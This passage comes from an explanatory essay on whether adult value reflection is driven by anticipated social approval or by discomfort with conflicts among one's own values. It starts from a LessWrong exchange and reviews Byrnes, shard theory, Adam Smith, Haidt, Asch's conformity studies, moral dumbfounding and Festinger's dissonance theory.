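# Do people form their values from their social surroundings or from a drive to resolve value conflicts?

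## The question and the exchange that posed it

Value formation is the process by which people come to care about things for their own sake, such as fairness or the welfare of animals. Much of it happens in childhood with little thought, but some happens later, when adults think about what they care about and occasionally change their minds. There are two competing accounts of this later stage. On the social account, people who think about their values are mostly anticipating, often without knowing it, how those around them will react to their conclusions. On the rival account, many people do this, but others find conflicts among their own values hard to bear and reason their way out of them, even towards conclusions their society rejects.

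A woman might love her dog and eat pork for years without seeing anything odd in this. Then a friend remarks that pigs seem to be about as clever as dogs, and she starts to think about it.

If the rival account is right about her, she is troubled because she treats two similar animals by different rules. She looks for a difference that would justify this. Perhaps dogs are cleverer, but she would not eat a stupid dog. Perhaps the difference is that farmers breed pigs for food, but she would not accept a dog farm on those grounds. Each time a justification fails, the discomfort comes back. It ends when she gives up pork, decides that she has been sentimental about dogs, or finds a difference that does justify the two rules, though she can also stop thinking about it.

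On the social account, the friend's remark instead makes her picture telling her parents at Sunday lunch that she won't be having the roast, and how pleased her friend would be to hear that she had said so. She will find "farmers breed pigs for food" a good answer if nearly everyone whose opinion she values eats meat, and a weak one if she has just moved in with vegetarians. She need not be calculating anything, and she would honestly report that she had been thinking about pigs.

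*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) offers a mechanism for this second story. Byrnes, who studies the brain with a view to AI safety, proposes that humans have an innate "Approval Reward": they feel good when someone they are attending to seems pleased with them, or when they merely imagine this. People often want something, such as candy, without wanting to want it, and Byrnes thinks these wishes about their own desires come mostly from Approval Reward. On his account, the desires people endorse in themselves are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols. The dog owner's wish to be someone who doesn't crave bacon would then come mainly from her sense of who would admire such a person.

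The woman could order the lentils under either account, so her choice alone doesn't show which one is true. Telling them apart would require changing one thing at a time. If the social account is right, her conclusion should shift when she hears the same argument in different company. If conflict among a person's own values drives reflection, someone who never cared about dogs should feel much less pull from the same remark at the same table.

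### The exchange on LessWrong

The question in this form comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence. In September 2025, the forum's readers were arguing over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent AI. Raemon defended the book's thesis in *The title is reasonable* (2025), and in the comments described how an AI system might notice tensions among its goals and try to remove them. The commenter 1a3orn liked the explanation but thought it rested on a mistaken picture of how humans deal with such tensions.

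1a3orn wrote that people sometimes describe the search for their "True Values" as if it took place in isolation. In this description, a person looks inward at their many "shards", weighs them against one another, arrives at a slightly more consistent set, and repeats the process. The term "shard" comes from a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that past rewards have built up. For example, when a friend smiles at a joke, the smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to the joke. Over time, the person develops a lasting inclination towards friendship that becomes active in the right settings.

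1a3orn argued instead that social surroundings almost completely dominate the process of finding one's values. In what appears to be the comment's conclusion, quoted in a reply, 1a3orn writes that humans cannot work out their true values apart from an environment, and that the most salient part of that environment is what the people around them are like and how they will react. In 1a3orn's view, people who think they are discovering facts about themselves are deceiving themselves, because they are actually running forward a function of themselves, their friends and their environment together.

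Raemon accepted this as a pretty good point about how human values tend to form, but doubted that it would carry over to AI. Raemon thought the lesson for humans was that people are probably wrong about how they revise their own values. If so, a convert's statement that she simply saw that it was wrong to eat pigs is weak support for the rival account, and a cynic's statement that he only went along with his friends is weak evidence too.

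Another commenter objected by asking how 1a3orn thought Jeremy Bentham had arrived at his views. Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer who died in 1832, concluded that animal suffering matters morally and that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality. The commenter asked whether he had computed how the relevant parts of his social circle would react, and then done whatever maximised the expected value of the reaction. The commenter granted that most human value formation works as 1a3orn described, but denied that all of it does. The commenter proposed that people also differ in "how much one is bothered by one's value dissonances", and that this trait operates independently of social surroundings. The commenter likened it to the need for cognition, psychologists' name for the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking.

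The question about Bentham is a little unfair as worded. Nobody in the thread had said that people consciously maximise anything, and a mechanism like the one Byrnes describes wouldn't require them to, since the pleasure of expected approval (or the dread of disapproval) would come immediately with the thought. Still, if Bentham's conclusions felt right to him because he sensed that somebody would approve, it should be possible to say who that was.

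1a3orn's conclusion also combines two separate claims, that other people's reactions steer reflection and that reflection does not uncover anything that was already there. Someone could accept the second claim and still agree with the objector. The dog owner who resolves her conflict by giving up pork may be making a new commitment, with no prior fact about her "true" view of pigs, and yet be doing it without regard to what anyone will think. Someone could also hold that true values exist and that people find them by noticing whose disapproval would make them ashamed. The dispute about social influence therefore does not depend on the old philosophical question of whether there are true values to find.

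### Four terms

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge actions, including their own. Cash is not a value in this sense because, as the website Clearer Thinking points out, people want it for the food, shelter, status and other things it gets them. Clearer Thinking counts as intrinsic values the things one values for their own sake "upon reflection". That condition makes sense in an exercise for finding out what one cares about, but it would prejudge the dispute here, which is about what reflection does. The dog owner, for example, valued her dog's welfare long before she reflected on that value.

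Reflection is thinking about one's own values in a way that can change them. Wondering whether pigs deserve as much concern as dogs is reflection, even if the person's values stay the same, while choosing between two animal charities by cost is ordinary practical reasoning.

Social modelling is predicting, knowingly or not, how other people will react to what one does or believes. The term does not imply insincerity. Byrnes stresses that people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching, as opposed to following them only when it benefits them. A woman who gave up pork because her friends' approval made it feel right may come to care about pigs as sincerely as anyone, and go on caring when she eats alone. So evidence that a value is sincere or persists in private does not by itself show that it arose without social modelling.

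Value dissonance is the discomfort of noticing that two of one's values conflict, or that one's conduct conflicts with a value. Shard theory suggests one reason people can be slow to notice such a conflict. If different settings activate different influences, a person's affection for their dog and appetite for bacon may seldom be active together. Other people see the conflict clearly but aren't bothered by it. The trait that the objector proposed concerns how much a conflict bothers someone once they have noticed it.

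### What "depends on the social environment" can mean

Much of the apparent disagreement in the thread comes from the word "environment", which covers at least three kinds of dependence on other people.

Other people supply the concepts and the facts. The dog owner did not invent the idea of animal suffering, and she has probably never tested a pig's intelligence. She learned the words for these things, and her beliefs about them, from what others wrote, taught and said. The same is true of anyone with a moral opinion, including Bentham. If the claim that nobody works out their values "apart from an environment" means only this, it is true, and the objector has no reason to resist it.

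Other people can also motivate someone to reflect. A student in a philosophy seminar may examine her views on eating meat only because the other members admire people who examine their views. Yet if they admire good reasoning whatever its conclusion, their approval explains why she examined her views but not why she reached the conclusion she did.

Finally, expected reactions can decide which conclusion a person accepts. The dog owner finds one answer convincing and another feeble because of how she expects the people she cares about to react to each. This can happen even when her motive to reflect is entirely private. She may lie awake thinking about the pig, run through the possible answers, and settle on "farmers breed them for it" because everyone at her table already accepts it.

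1a3orn spoke of a function of the self, the friends and the environment. Friends influence the result in two ways, which can be separated by writing the function as v′ = F(s, i, r), where v′ is the values a person holds after reflecting, s is the person's existing values and temperament, i is the concepts and information others have provided, and r is the reactions the person expects. Both sides agree that v′ depends on i. The dispute over conclusions is about whether v′ would change if r changed while s and i stayed the same. The dispute over motive is about what gets a person to reflect, since F applies only once they do.

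In this notation, the objector's claim about s is that some people have a trait that makes v′ respond strongly to conflicts within s and hardly at all to changes in r. 1a3orn's function allows for such people because the self is one of its inputs, but it would then give no grounds for calling them self-deceived.

"Independent of social surroundings" needs the same care. The proposal requires only that discomfort with inconsistency shapes a person's values whatever others think at the time. The objector can hardly have meant that upbringing has no effect on whether inconsistency bothers a person. A child whose parents praised her for catching contradictions may grow up unable to ignore them. Her sensitivity would then have a social origin, but decades later it could still lead her to values that go against what her neighbours expect of her.

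1a3orn and the objector can fully agree that society provides the material for moral thought and still disagree about what prompts people to think and what determines their conclusions. They disagree most sharply about what determines the conclusions. If expected reactions only prompted people to start thinking, there would be little reason to describe reflection as predicting those reactions.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

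The strong claim is that all reflection is social: whenever thinking about one's values changes them, the reactions one expects from others determine the result. The weak claim is that this is usually true. 1a3orn's wording supports either reading, since "almost completely" allows exceptions and "no such thing" does not. The objector answered the strong claim and conceded the weak one. Byrnes holds a clear version of the weak claim, writing that people's preferences about their own desires come "mostly (though not exclusively)" from Approval Reward.

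One good case would be enough to refute the strong claim. Someone would have to reflect, reach a conclusion that every audience they cared about would reject, and accept it anyway because it resolved a conflict among values they already held. Public hostility to the conclusion is not enough, because people often care more about a dozen friends than about the nation, and those friends may approve of a view that scandalises the nation.

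Defenders of the strong claim can also reply that the audience may be imaginary. A lonely dissenter can feel the approval of a dead teacher, or of readers not yet born. This reply is reasonable, since Approval Reward is supposed to respond to imagined approval as well as real approval. But it threatens to make the strong claim untestable, because we can always imagine someone who would have liked a given conclusion. To keep the claim testable, its defenders would have to identify the audience, and what it would approve of, from evidence other than the conclusion itself. Letters in which the dissenter kept asking what the old teacher would have said would be enough. If the dissenter instead settled on the conclusion and only afterwards imagined future readers approving, then the reasoning determined the audience. Byrnes notes that influence runs in this direction too, since a person's endorsed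 desires can change whom they admire, and so whose approval they feel. The order of events therefore matters a lot, and in historical cases it is often hard to establish.

The weak claim, that most reflection is social, is about proportions, so no single case can refute it. Even if Bentham was everything the objector supposed, the claim could still be true. Evidence against it would have to come from many ordinary people. Researchers could vary the reactions people expect while keeping the arguments the same, and separately vary the conflict among people's values. If most people's conclusions changed with the value conflict but not with the expected reactions, that would count heavily against the weak claim. The reverse result would support it.

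The answer also depends on whether "most" refers to most people, most changes of mind, or most current moral views traced back to their origins. The objector meant something like the last when comparing the growth of values with the history of science and technology, where a purely social account would be broadly right but miss something important. Nearly everyone who believes that the Earth goes round the Sun believes it because others told them so, but somebody first had to work it out from the movements of the planets. If a few people reach a moral view by reasoning and millions later adopt it from their friends, a count of changed minds would put the social share close to 100 per cent but show almost nothing about where the view came from.

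## Forming values by anticipating how others will react

According to the social account, people naturally find others' approval rewarding, and they come to want, for its own sake, whatever has brought them rewards in the past. When they reflect on their values, they compare the options by how good each one feels to think about. So a person who reflects is largely working out which conclusion the people she cares about would approve of, even if it seems to her that she is thinking about the question itself.

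Byrnes argues that humans have an innate drive to take pride in conduct that would impress the people they admire. Alternatively, people might learn to enjoy approval because it brings help, jobs and invitations. Byrnes objects that usefulness alone cannot turn a habit into a value. Using a bookmark is usually a good idea, yet nobody treats it as a moral rule, and a reader whose book is too fragile for one will readily give up the habit. People feel quite differently about honesty. This contrast doesn't quite establish that the drive is innate, because parents teach honesty as a moral matter and don't teach bookmark use that way, which might be enough to explain the difference. But the social account doesn't require the drive to be innate. A craving for approval that someone learned at three may influence them at forty as much as an innate one would.

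Byrnes's 2025 essay *Social drives 1* explains more exactly how rewards produce desires. He uses "reward" to mean a signal in the brain, so cheese is not itself a reward, though a hungry mouse that eats it will probably get several reward signals. A desire is a learned concept that comes to seem good in itself because it was active just before such a signal. Byrnes adds that the brain promptly unlearns desires that stop predicting reward.

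People can keep values for decades after leaving the community that taught them, which is difficult for this account to explain. A man who grew up in a strict church and moved to the city at twenty may still be unable to lie at sixty, even though his colleagues wouldn't think less of him for lying. The account can explain this only if something still rewards him for honesty, and Byrnes suggests that the reward is approval he imagines.

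Byrnes also holds that moral reasoning consists of thinking thoughts and noticing that some seem good and others bad. This is plausible, but it doesn't favour either side. Someone who thinks that people reason their way out of conflicts among their values can agree, and add that a contradiction is one of the things that feels bad. That reply wouldn't work if the bad feeling were itself a fear of losing status.

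The weak point in the argument is the word "largely", because even if feelings decide the outcome of reflection, they need not come from expected approval. Byrnes himself describes another source, which he calls Sympathy Reward. People feel pleasure when their friends and idols seem happy, and displeasure when they seem to suffer. He thinks many innate drives contribute to moral reasoning, and sympathy and approval are probably the two most important. If so, a woman who winces at the thought of a pig in a slaughterhouse may not be predicting how anyone will react to her.

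Byrnes gives an example in which the two rewards conflict. Sympathy alone would tempt us to slip a magical antidepressant, if one existed, into an unhappy person's drink, and he thinks Approval Reward pushes us not to. Most people would say they hold back because the decision isn't theirs to make. Byrnes could reply that they feel this so strongly because the people around them admire respect for others' choices. But he doesn't measure how much either reward contributes, so the argument so far supports only the conclusion that expected approval is one of several influences on reflection, and perhaps a large one.

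### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

The social account is much older than theories about reward signals. The Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith described a version in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith thought that a person who grew up in complete solitude could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror. In society, other people serve as that mirror. He sees them approve of some of his actions and recoil from others, and he begins to look at himself through their eyes.

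Real onlookers make poor judges, however, because they often don't know why he acted as he did and may have something to gain or lose. So he learns to imagine a spectator who knows the facts and has no stake in the outcome, and to ask whether this impartial spectator could sympathise with his conduct. In effect he divides himself into two people, one who acts and one who judges. Smith thought that people who judge themselves this way want to deserve praise as well as receive it, so a sensible man takes little pleasure in praise for something he didn't do.

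Someone who has got this far can defy actual public opinion, though Smith did not think it was easy. One of his examples was Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant executed in Toulouse in 1762 for murdering his son, although he was innocent. Smith doubted that a clear conscience would be enough for a man in that position. He thought that when everyone else condemns us, our inner judge begins to hesitate, and the only real comfort left is the thought of a God who knows the truth. This seems right as psychology, and it suggests that the inner judge has not become wholly independent of living people, since their unanimous contempt can still shake him.

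If a person bases the spectator's opinions on the reactions of real neighbours, and removes only their bias and ignorance of the facts, the spectator will keep any prejudice that all the neighbours share. For example, Smith observed that even Plato and Aristotle accepted the common Greek practice of leaving unwanted infants to die, because custom had made it familiar. A person might correct his spectator by reasoning, for instance by noticing that he would condemn anyone who left a two-year-old to die, but then the reasoning explains his new conclusion and the spectator only endorses it.

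### Haidt's six links

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt included social influence in his social intuitionist model of moral judgment, presented in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in the mind, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of the steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is slower and takes effort, and the person is aware of at least some of the steps. His central claim is that intuitions cause most moral judgments and that reasoning usually comes afterwards.

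The model has six links. Suppose Anna hears that a neighbour, Robert, has had his healthy old dog put down because he was moving to a smaller flat. She immediately feels that this was wrong (the intuitive judgment link). If someone asks her why, she looks for arguments to support the verdict she has already reached (the post hoc reasoning link). She then puts those arguments to her friend Ben (the reasoned persuasion link). Haidt thinks people rarely persuade each other this way, and that when they do, the arguments work by triggering a new feeling in the listener rather than by their logic. Even without arguments, Anna's condemnation alone can make Robert's conduct feel wrong to Ben (the social persuasion link).

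So far, reasoning has changed a judgment only through another person, but the other two links are private. In what Haidt calls the reasoned judgment link, Anna might argue herself out of her first verdict by logic alone. He expects this mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has plenty of spare mental capacity. If the intuition is strong, she will usually end up with two attitudes, saying that Robert did nothing wrong while still feeling that he did. In the private reflection link, she might picture herself in Robert's position, with nobody willing to take an old dog, and feel pity for him that competes with her disapproval. She may then go with the stronger feeling or use a principle to choose between them.

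Haidt wrote that many people can remember changing their minds on a moral issue just by mulling it over. He suspected that some of these memories are illusions, but allowed that others may be real, particularly among philosophers. He also thought that solitary moral reasoning may be common among people with a high need for cognition, a trait that the objector on LessWrong likened to being bothered by value dissonance. He hypothesized that private reasoning rarely overrides people's first intuitions, and he presented the whole model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. Haidt therefore supports the weak claim, which a single counterexample such as Bentham would not refute.

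Haidt's support for social modelling in particular is less clear. Ben may come to share Anna's view of Robert without predicting how Anna will react to him. He may just pick up the opinions of people he likes, much as people unconsciously copy one another's posture and mannerisms. An experiment by Chen, Shechter and Chaiken (1996), which Haidt cites, comes closer to showing social modelling. Participants who expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew expressed attitudes closer to the partner's before the discussion began. Expecting the conversation was apparently enough to change at least what they said.

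### How Approval Reward is supposed to work

Haidt's model doesn't explain why a friend's opinion feels so compelling. Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem responds to other people's feelings, and he wants to know whether AI systems should have anything similar. If Carol admires Doris, the circuit gives Carol Sympathy Reward when Doris is enjoying her dinner and Approval Reward when Doris is thinking warmly about Carol. The signal is stronger when the other person causes more bodily arousal, which Byrnes treats as a measure of how important they seem. It also depends on whether Carol's brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, so an enemy's scorn may not hurt her at all. The circuit is hypothetical, and Byrnes says he knows of nobody who has found the neurons that would record who is a friend and who is an enemy.

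Byrnes argues that the brain can produce the reward from thought alone, even when Doris isn't there, which is most of the time. He uses fear of spiders to explain why. The genome can build a detector for the sight of a large spider, but not for the belief that one is nearby. If only the sight caused a bad signal, a frightened person would soon learn to stop the signal by closing her eyes. So the brain has to generalise from seeing the spider to thinking about it before it produces the signal. In the same way, Carol gets a reward when she realises, an hour later, that a puzzling remark of Doris's was a compliment. She gets a weaker one if she only imagines Doris finding out about something good she has done.

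Because this is so easy to do, Byrnes thinks people do it constantly. He would not be surprised if some people thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, and he thinks the resulting pleasure is often what we call pride. For example, a person in baggy jeans feels a little proud of them if her friends like baggy jeans. His evidence is mostly introspective. When someone important to him compliments one of his essays, he gets an urge to reread it, and he eventually decided that he was imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it. Other people may not work the same way, and Byrnes grants that the link between thinking about oneself and thinking about how one looks to others may be weaker in some people.

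Byrnes uses that link to explain how people form values. When Carol thinks of herself doing something, rather than just doing it, she tends to see herself as another person would, so the thought feels good if her friends admire what she is doing. Byrnes thinks the desires people regard as truly their own are mostly the ones that feel good in such thoughts. Suppose Carol likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends praise solitary walks and find reading embarrassing, she will probably think of walking as what she really wants and complain that she is addicted to her book. If her friends were bookish, she would blame her restlessness for keeping her from reading. Her original desires to read and to walk may be equally strong in both cases.

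The same mechanism is meant to explain why people follow norms, and why they are so choosy about whose norms they follow. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds, whom they find impressive, and ignore or deliberately offend forty-year-olds. The mechanism also applies when there is no norm to follow, since someone who invents a new style of dress still hopes that the right people will like it.

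Byrnes extends this to punishing others. If Doris admires honesty, Carol will want Doris to associate her with honesty, and scolding a liar in front of Doris should help. A reader objected that this works only where people already punish what they dislike. If nobody had ever seen such punishment, Doris would have no reason to infer from the scolding that Carol valued honesty, so Carol would expect no approval and nobody would start punishing. The reader thought sympathy with victims might explain the first punishments of harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

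In reply, Byrnes added an earlier stage. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one. Beth's pleading makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain starts to class Beth as an enemy, and Alice gets angry with her. Approval plays no part in this. Everyone sees scenes like this and learns that people get angry about things they think are bad. Carol can then use anger to show what she stands for. If Ella lies and Carol gets angry with her, Doris will conclude that Carol cares about honesty. Carol expects this, so the idea of getting angry appeals to her. Byrnes admitted that he had not worked out in detail how a brain reclassifies a friend as an enemy, and the reader found the new version plausible, pending those details.

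The repair seems to me the sort of thing the account needs elsewhere too.

The account starts from likes and dislikes that don't depend on approval, and values in general need such a starting point. If Carol prizes honesty because Doris does, and Doris because her own friends do, someone must once have cared about honesty for another reason, unless the whole group settled on it by chance. Byrnes accepts both possibilities. He thinks people can come to care deeply about almost anything because others do, while drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain gently push a group's norms in less arbitrary directions. Approval Reward therefore explains why people keep a value better than it explains where the value came from.

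### Conformity, with lines and with moral dilemmas

The psychologist Solomon Asch, in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), measured how far people will go along with a group that is plainly wrong. He seated a male student in a classroom with a group of others, usually seven to nine, and asked each of them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. The others were working with Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The student heard all but one of them answer before his turn. The task was easy. Students in a control group, who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time.

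Of the 123 students who faced the group, 94 gave in at least once, including 6 who did so every time, and 29 (24 per cent) never gave in. Over the 12 rounds, 36.8 per cent of their answers were wrong. Asch was struck by how widely people differed. He stressed that most answers were correct in spite of the majority, and warned against treating submission as the model for all social influence. Researchers who doubted the effect have since repeated the experiment and found it again, according to PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023).

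Twelve rounds of judging lines can't show that the 29 were immune to social pressure. Some of Asch's students came from a small college that taught them to form their own convictions and stand up for them. They gave in on 33.4 per cent of the critical rounds, compared with 43.0 and 39.3 per cent at the two other colleges, but the differences were not statistically significant. Asch found this puzzling and suggested that these students may have had the hardest task, because the others in the room were often their friends.

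The experiment is also a poor guide to values, for two reasons. First, a student who says the wrong number may still believe his eyes, and people who conform in a group often stop once the pressure is gone. Second, when seven people agree about a line, their agreement is evidence about its length. In v′ = F(s, i, r), Asch changed i and r together, so a student could have given in because he expected ridicule or because he thought he must have misjudged the line.

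Experiments with moral questions only partly address the first of these problems. Psychologists have used the same set-up over Zoom, asking 120 people about dilemmas in which one can sacrifice somebody to save others. Some answered alone, and others answered among strangers whom the researchers had told what to say. The strangers' answers affected responses to half of the dilemmas, as well as the overall results. Even very young children respond to such pressure. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) asked 132 preschoolers, on average not quite four years old, to judge moral events, breaches of convention and the lengths of lines, first alone and then after watching two other children who consistently gave wrong answers. The children conformed on all three tasks, but more on conventions than on morals or lines. If acts seemed wrong only because of expected reactions, we would not expect children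 to treat the two kinds of rule differently. Among adults, Hornsey and colleagues found in 2003 that people with a strong moral basis for an attitude are, at least sometimes, less likely to conform.

Participants in Bostyn and Roets (2017) conformed more to majorities who refused to break a moral rule than to majorities who would break it for a better outcome, which looks more like concern for reputation. Bostyn and Roets thought that people were shifting their answers strategically. This is plausible, since a person who says she would never kill an innocent man may seem safer to be around than one who says it depends. But Hennig and Rebholz pointed out in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research* that the original experiment recorded people's judgments only after they had learned the majority's view. Without a first answer for comparison, it could not show that anyone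 had shifted strategically.

There is good evidence that other people's opinions change the moral judgments people state, but hardly any here that anticipating a stranger's reaction changes what they value. A fairer test would use friends instead of strangers and ask people again in private some weeks later.

### Moral dumbfounding

In Haidt's model, reasons also usually come after the verdict. His best-known evidence for this comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while on holiday in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer as a result. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy put the story to students at the University of Virginia, and an interviewer argued against whatever reasons they gave for condemning it. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman,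 Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that the study had only 31 participants. At first 20 per cent said that what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. The others kept to their verdict, and many people challenged in this way eventually say that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know that it is. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. If people keep a judgment after losing every reason they gave for it, they presumably didn't hold it because of those reasons.

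Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students still had their reasons. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. These students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (about 25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the act. None of those who then heard the interviewer insist that nobody had been or would be harmed changed their verdict. During the interview, 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by Haidt's standard. Yet all 21 said soon afterwards that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency,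 most of those concerned said that they had felt under pressure, or had assumed that they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred. The interviewer's apparent expectations had changed what they were willing to say but had very little effect on what they believed, which could also happen in any experiment on conformity.

The third study looked for people who really had no reasons for their verdict. Among 53 students, 14 accepted both that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still condemned the act. In interviews, one of them withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been describing what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict and could not or would not resolve the conflict, a result Royzman and colleagues report as 1 in 53.

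The study can't show that dumbfounding is as rare as this figure suggests, because only a handful of the 53 could have been dumbfounded. The figure also depends on counting a belief in harm as a reason, but some students may have condemned the siblings first and come to expect harm because of that. Royzman and colleagues accept that this can happen, and the order of the surveys does not rule it out, since their students gave a verdict four weeks before saying whether they believed the story. According to the web page *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Bjorklund found that giving people a mental task to do at the same time made them more dumbfounded without changing their judgments. This would be expected if reasoning only supplies the justification, though distraction might also just make it harder to put good reasons into words.

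Even if Haidt is right about Julie and Mark, the case gives the social account only limited support. Dumbfounding, where it occurs, counts against the idea that people reason their way to their verdicts, but it does not show that they reach them by anticipating approval. A flash of revulsion at incest could be an innate aversion, or a lesson from childhood that no longer depends on anyone's opinion, rather than a prediction of what one's friends will say.

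### The imagined audience

Asch's students could see the people they were disagreeing with. But someone who holds an unpopular value for years may have no supporters around them, so a social explanation has to include an imagined audience, as Byrnes's does. He thinks that people who see themselves as rebelling against norms in order to be authentic are almost certainly following norms from somewhere else. Perhaps they admire film characters, historical figures, or the idea of being unique.

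People clearly form some of their values by anticipating how others will react, as groups of teenage rebels illustrate. But for any conclusion, one can imagine someone who would admire it, so the account is testable only if it rules out some outcomes.

Byrnes says that imagined approval is much weaker than approval from someone physically present. If his mechanism is right, a woman whose friends all dislike one of her convictions should keep quiet about it, soften, or drift away and find friends who share it, and Byrnes describes people doing this. If she stays among the same friends for years, cares what they think of her, and argues with them openly without a single ally, she should not remain as convinced as ever, unless some absent idol matters to her more than all her friends together.

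A dead teacher's pupils may be certain of his opinions, but reformers who expect future generations to thank them rarely have independent information about what people will believe in two hundred years. They expect agreement because they think they are right, so the expected agreement can hardly be the reason they think so, though it may still comfort them and help them persevere. If the social account is right, people should never reach a conclusion that, as far as they know, everyone they admire at the time would reject.

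One could also test what happens when someone learns that their imagined audience disagrees with them. Suppose the dog owner has given up pork and pictures the approval of her late grandmother, who was kind to animals. She then finds a letter in which her grandmother makes fun of vegetarians. If the imagined approval sustained her conviction, pork should start to seem a little more acceptable to her. If she is only disappointed in her grandmother, and most people react this way to such discoveries, that seriously weakens the social account. Its defenders could reply that she now imagines someone else's approval, but they would have to identify that person and show that the person's opinion mattered to her before she read the letter.

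## Being bothered by conflicts among one's own values

If a person keeps an unpopular conviction for years and nobody she admires shares it, she must have some reason other than approval. The objector on LessWrong would say she keeps it to avoid discomfort, because dropping it would bring back a conflict among her own values. Psychologists have studied this kind of discomfort since the 1950s, but mostly in students who had to argue for something they didn't believe. They have seldom paid much attention to which students it bothered most.

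### What conflicts with what

Two of the dog owner's values conflict if she can't act fully on both. Say she cares about pigs and about her father, who spends all morning cooking a pork roast. She can care about both without contradiction, and most people who love more than one thing live with conflicts like this. She can decide that one matters more on this occasion, or ring him the day before and ask for something else.

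If someone thinks it is wrong to eat pigs but eats pork anyway, her conduct conflicts with one of her values. She could resolve the conflict by giving up pork, without changing any of her values.

Her judgments are inconsistent in the logician's sense if she accepts all of the following:

1. It is wrong to kill dogs for food.
2. It is not wrong to kill pigs for food.
3. Dogs and pigs don't differ in any way that bears on whether killing them for food is wrong.

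These can't all be true, so she has to give up at least one, though logic alone doesn't determine which. She could hold all three without eating any pork, for example if she had never liked the taste of meat.

A person might be sensitive to one of these problems and not to the others. A philosophy lecturer, for example, might be unable to bear a contradiction in print but still eat bacon he thinks he shouldn't. The objector's phrase "value dissonances" doesn't distinguish between the problems, and most of the experiments concern conduct.

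### Festinger's theory and its rivals

In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), the social psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when they notice a clash between two of their "cognitions", by which he meant beliefs, attitudes and knowledge of their own conduct. The discomfort motivates them to remove the clash, and to avoid anything that would make it worse. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, a review of the theory and its successors, gives the example of someone who strongly disapproves of the meat industry and eats pork chops at a family dinner. The chops clash with her attitude, but the dinner fits her wish to get on with her family. Festinger therefore treated the size of the dissonance as a proportion, in which important cognitions have more weight. One way to write it is

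M = D / (D + C)

where D is the total importance of the cognitions that clash with what she is doing and C is the total importance of those that fit it. If her objection to the meat industry has a weight of 6 and the pleasure of the dinner a weight of 4, M is 0.6. If her family matters more to her, so that the dinner has a weight of 14, M falls to 0.3, although she objects to the meat industry as much as before. So even in Festinger's theory other people's approval can ease the discomfort. It just isn't the source of it.

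Some of Festinger's examples don't involve conduct. In one, a person believes both that people will soon reach the moon and that nobody will be able to build a craft that can leave the atmosphere. Holding these two beliefs harms nobody. If it is still unpleasant, then contradiction itself is unpleasant, which must be true for the rival account of reflection to be correct.

Most later research was about people who say things they don't believe. In the best-known experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on very dull tasks and then tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Some students got $1 for this and others got $20. When an interviewer later asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, the students who got $1 gave higher ratings. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $1 is a much poorer excuse for a lie than $20, so the students who got $1 reduced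 the conflict between their words and their beliefs by coming to believe what they had said.

Other psychologists accepted the result but disagreed about what had bothered the students. Elliot Aronson thought the discomfort came from a conflict between conduct and self-image, because the students saw themselves as honest and had just told a lie. Someone who already considered himself a liar should therefore feel no discomfort. Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio argued in 1984 that people are bothered by feeling responsible for something bad, such as wasting a stranger's hour, whether or not they have been inconsistent. Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues replied in 1996 with experiments in which students wrote a statement they didn't believe and then threw it away, so it could mislead nobody. The views of students who had felt free to refuse still shifted towards what they had written.

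James Tedeschi and colleagues suggested in *Cognitive Dissonance: Private Ratiocination or Public Spectacle?* (1971) that the students only wanted to look consistent to the experimenter, and that their real opinions might not have changed.

This disagreement matters for the dispute about reflection. A person who finds contradiction itself painful could reason her way to a conclusion that nobody around her likes. But if the pain comes from a damaged self-image, defenders of the social account can say that she took her idea of a good self from people she admires, much as Adam Smith described people learning to judge themselves through a spectator's eyes. And if the pain comes from having harmed somebody, it looks more like sympathy than a concern for consistency. Researchers still disagree after almost 70 years. *Vicarious Dissonance*, a meta-analysis, lists self-concept, personal responsibility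 and social norms among the triggers that different researchers consider necessary.

### The replication in 39 laboratories

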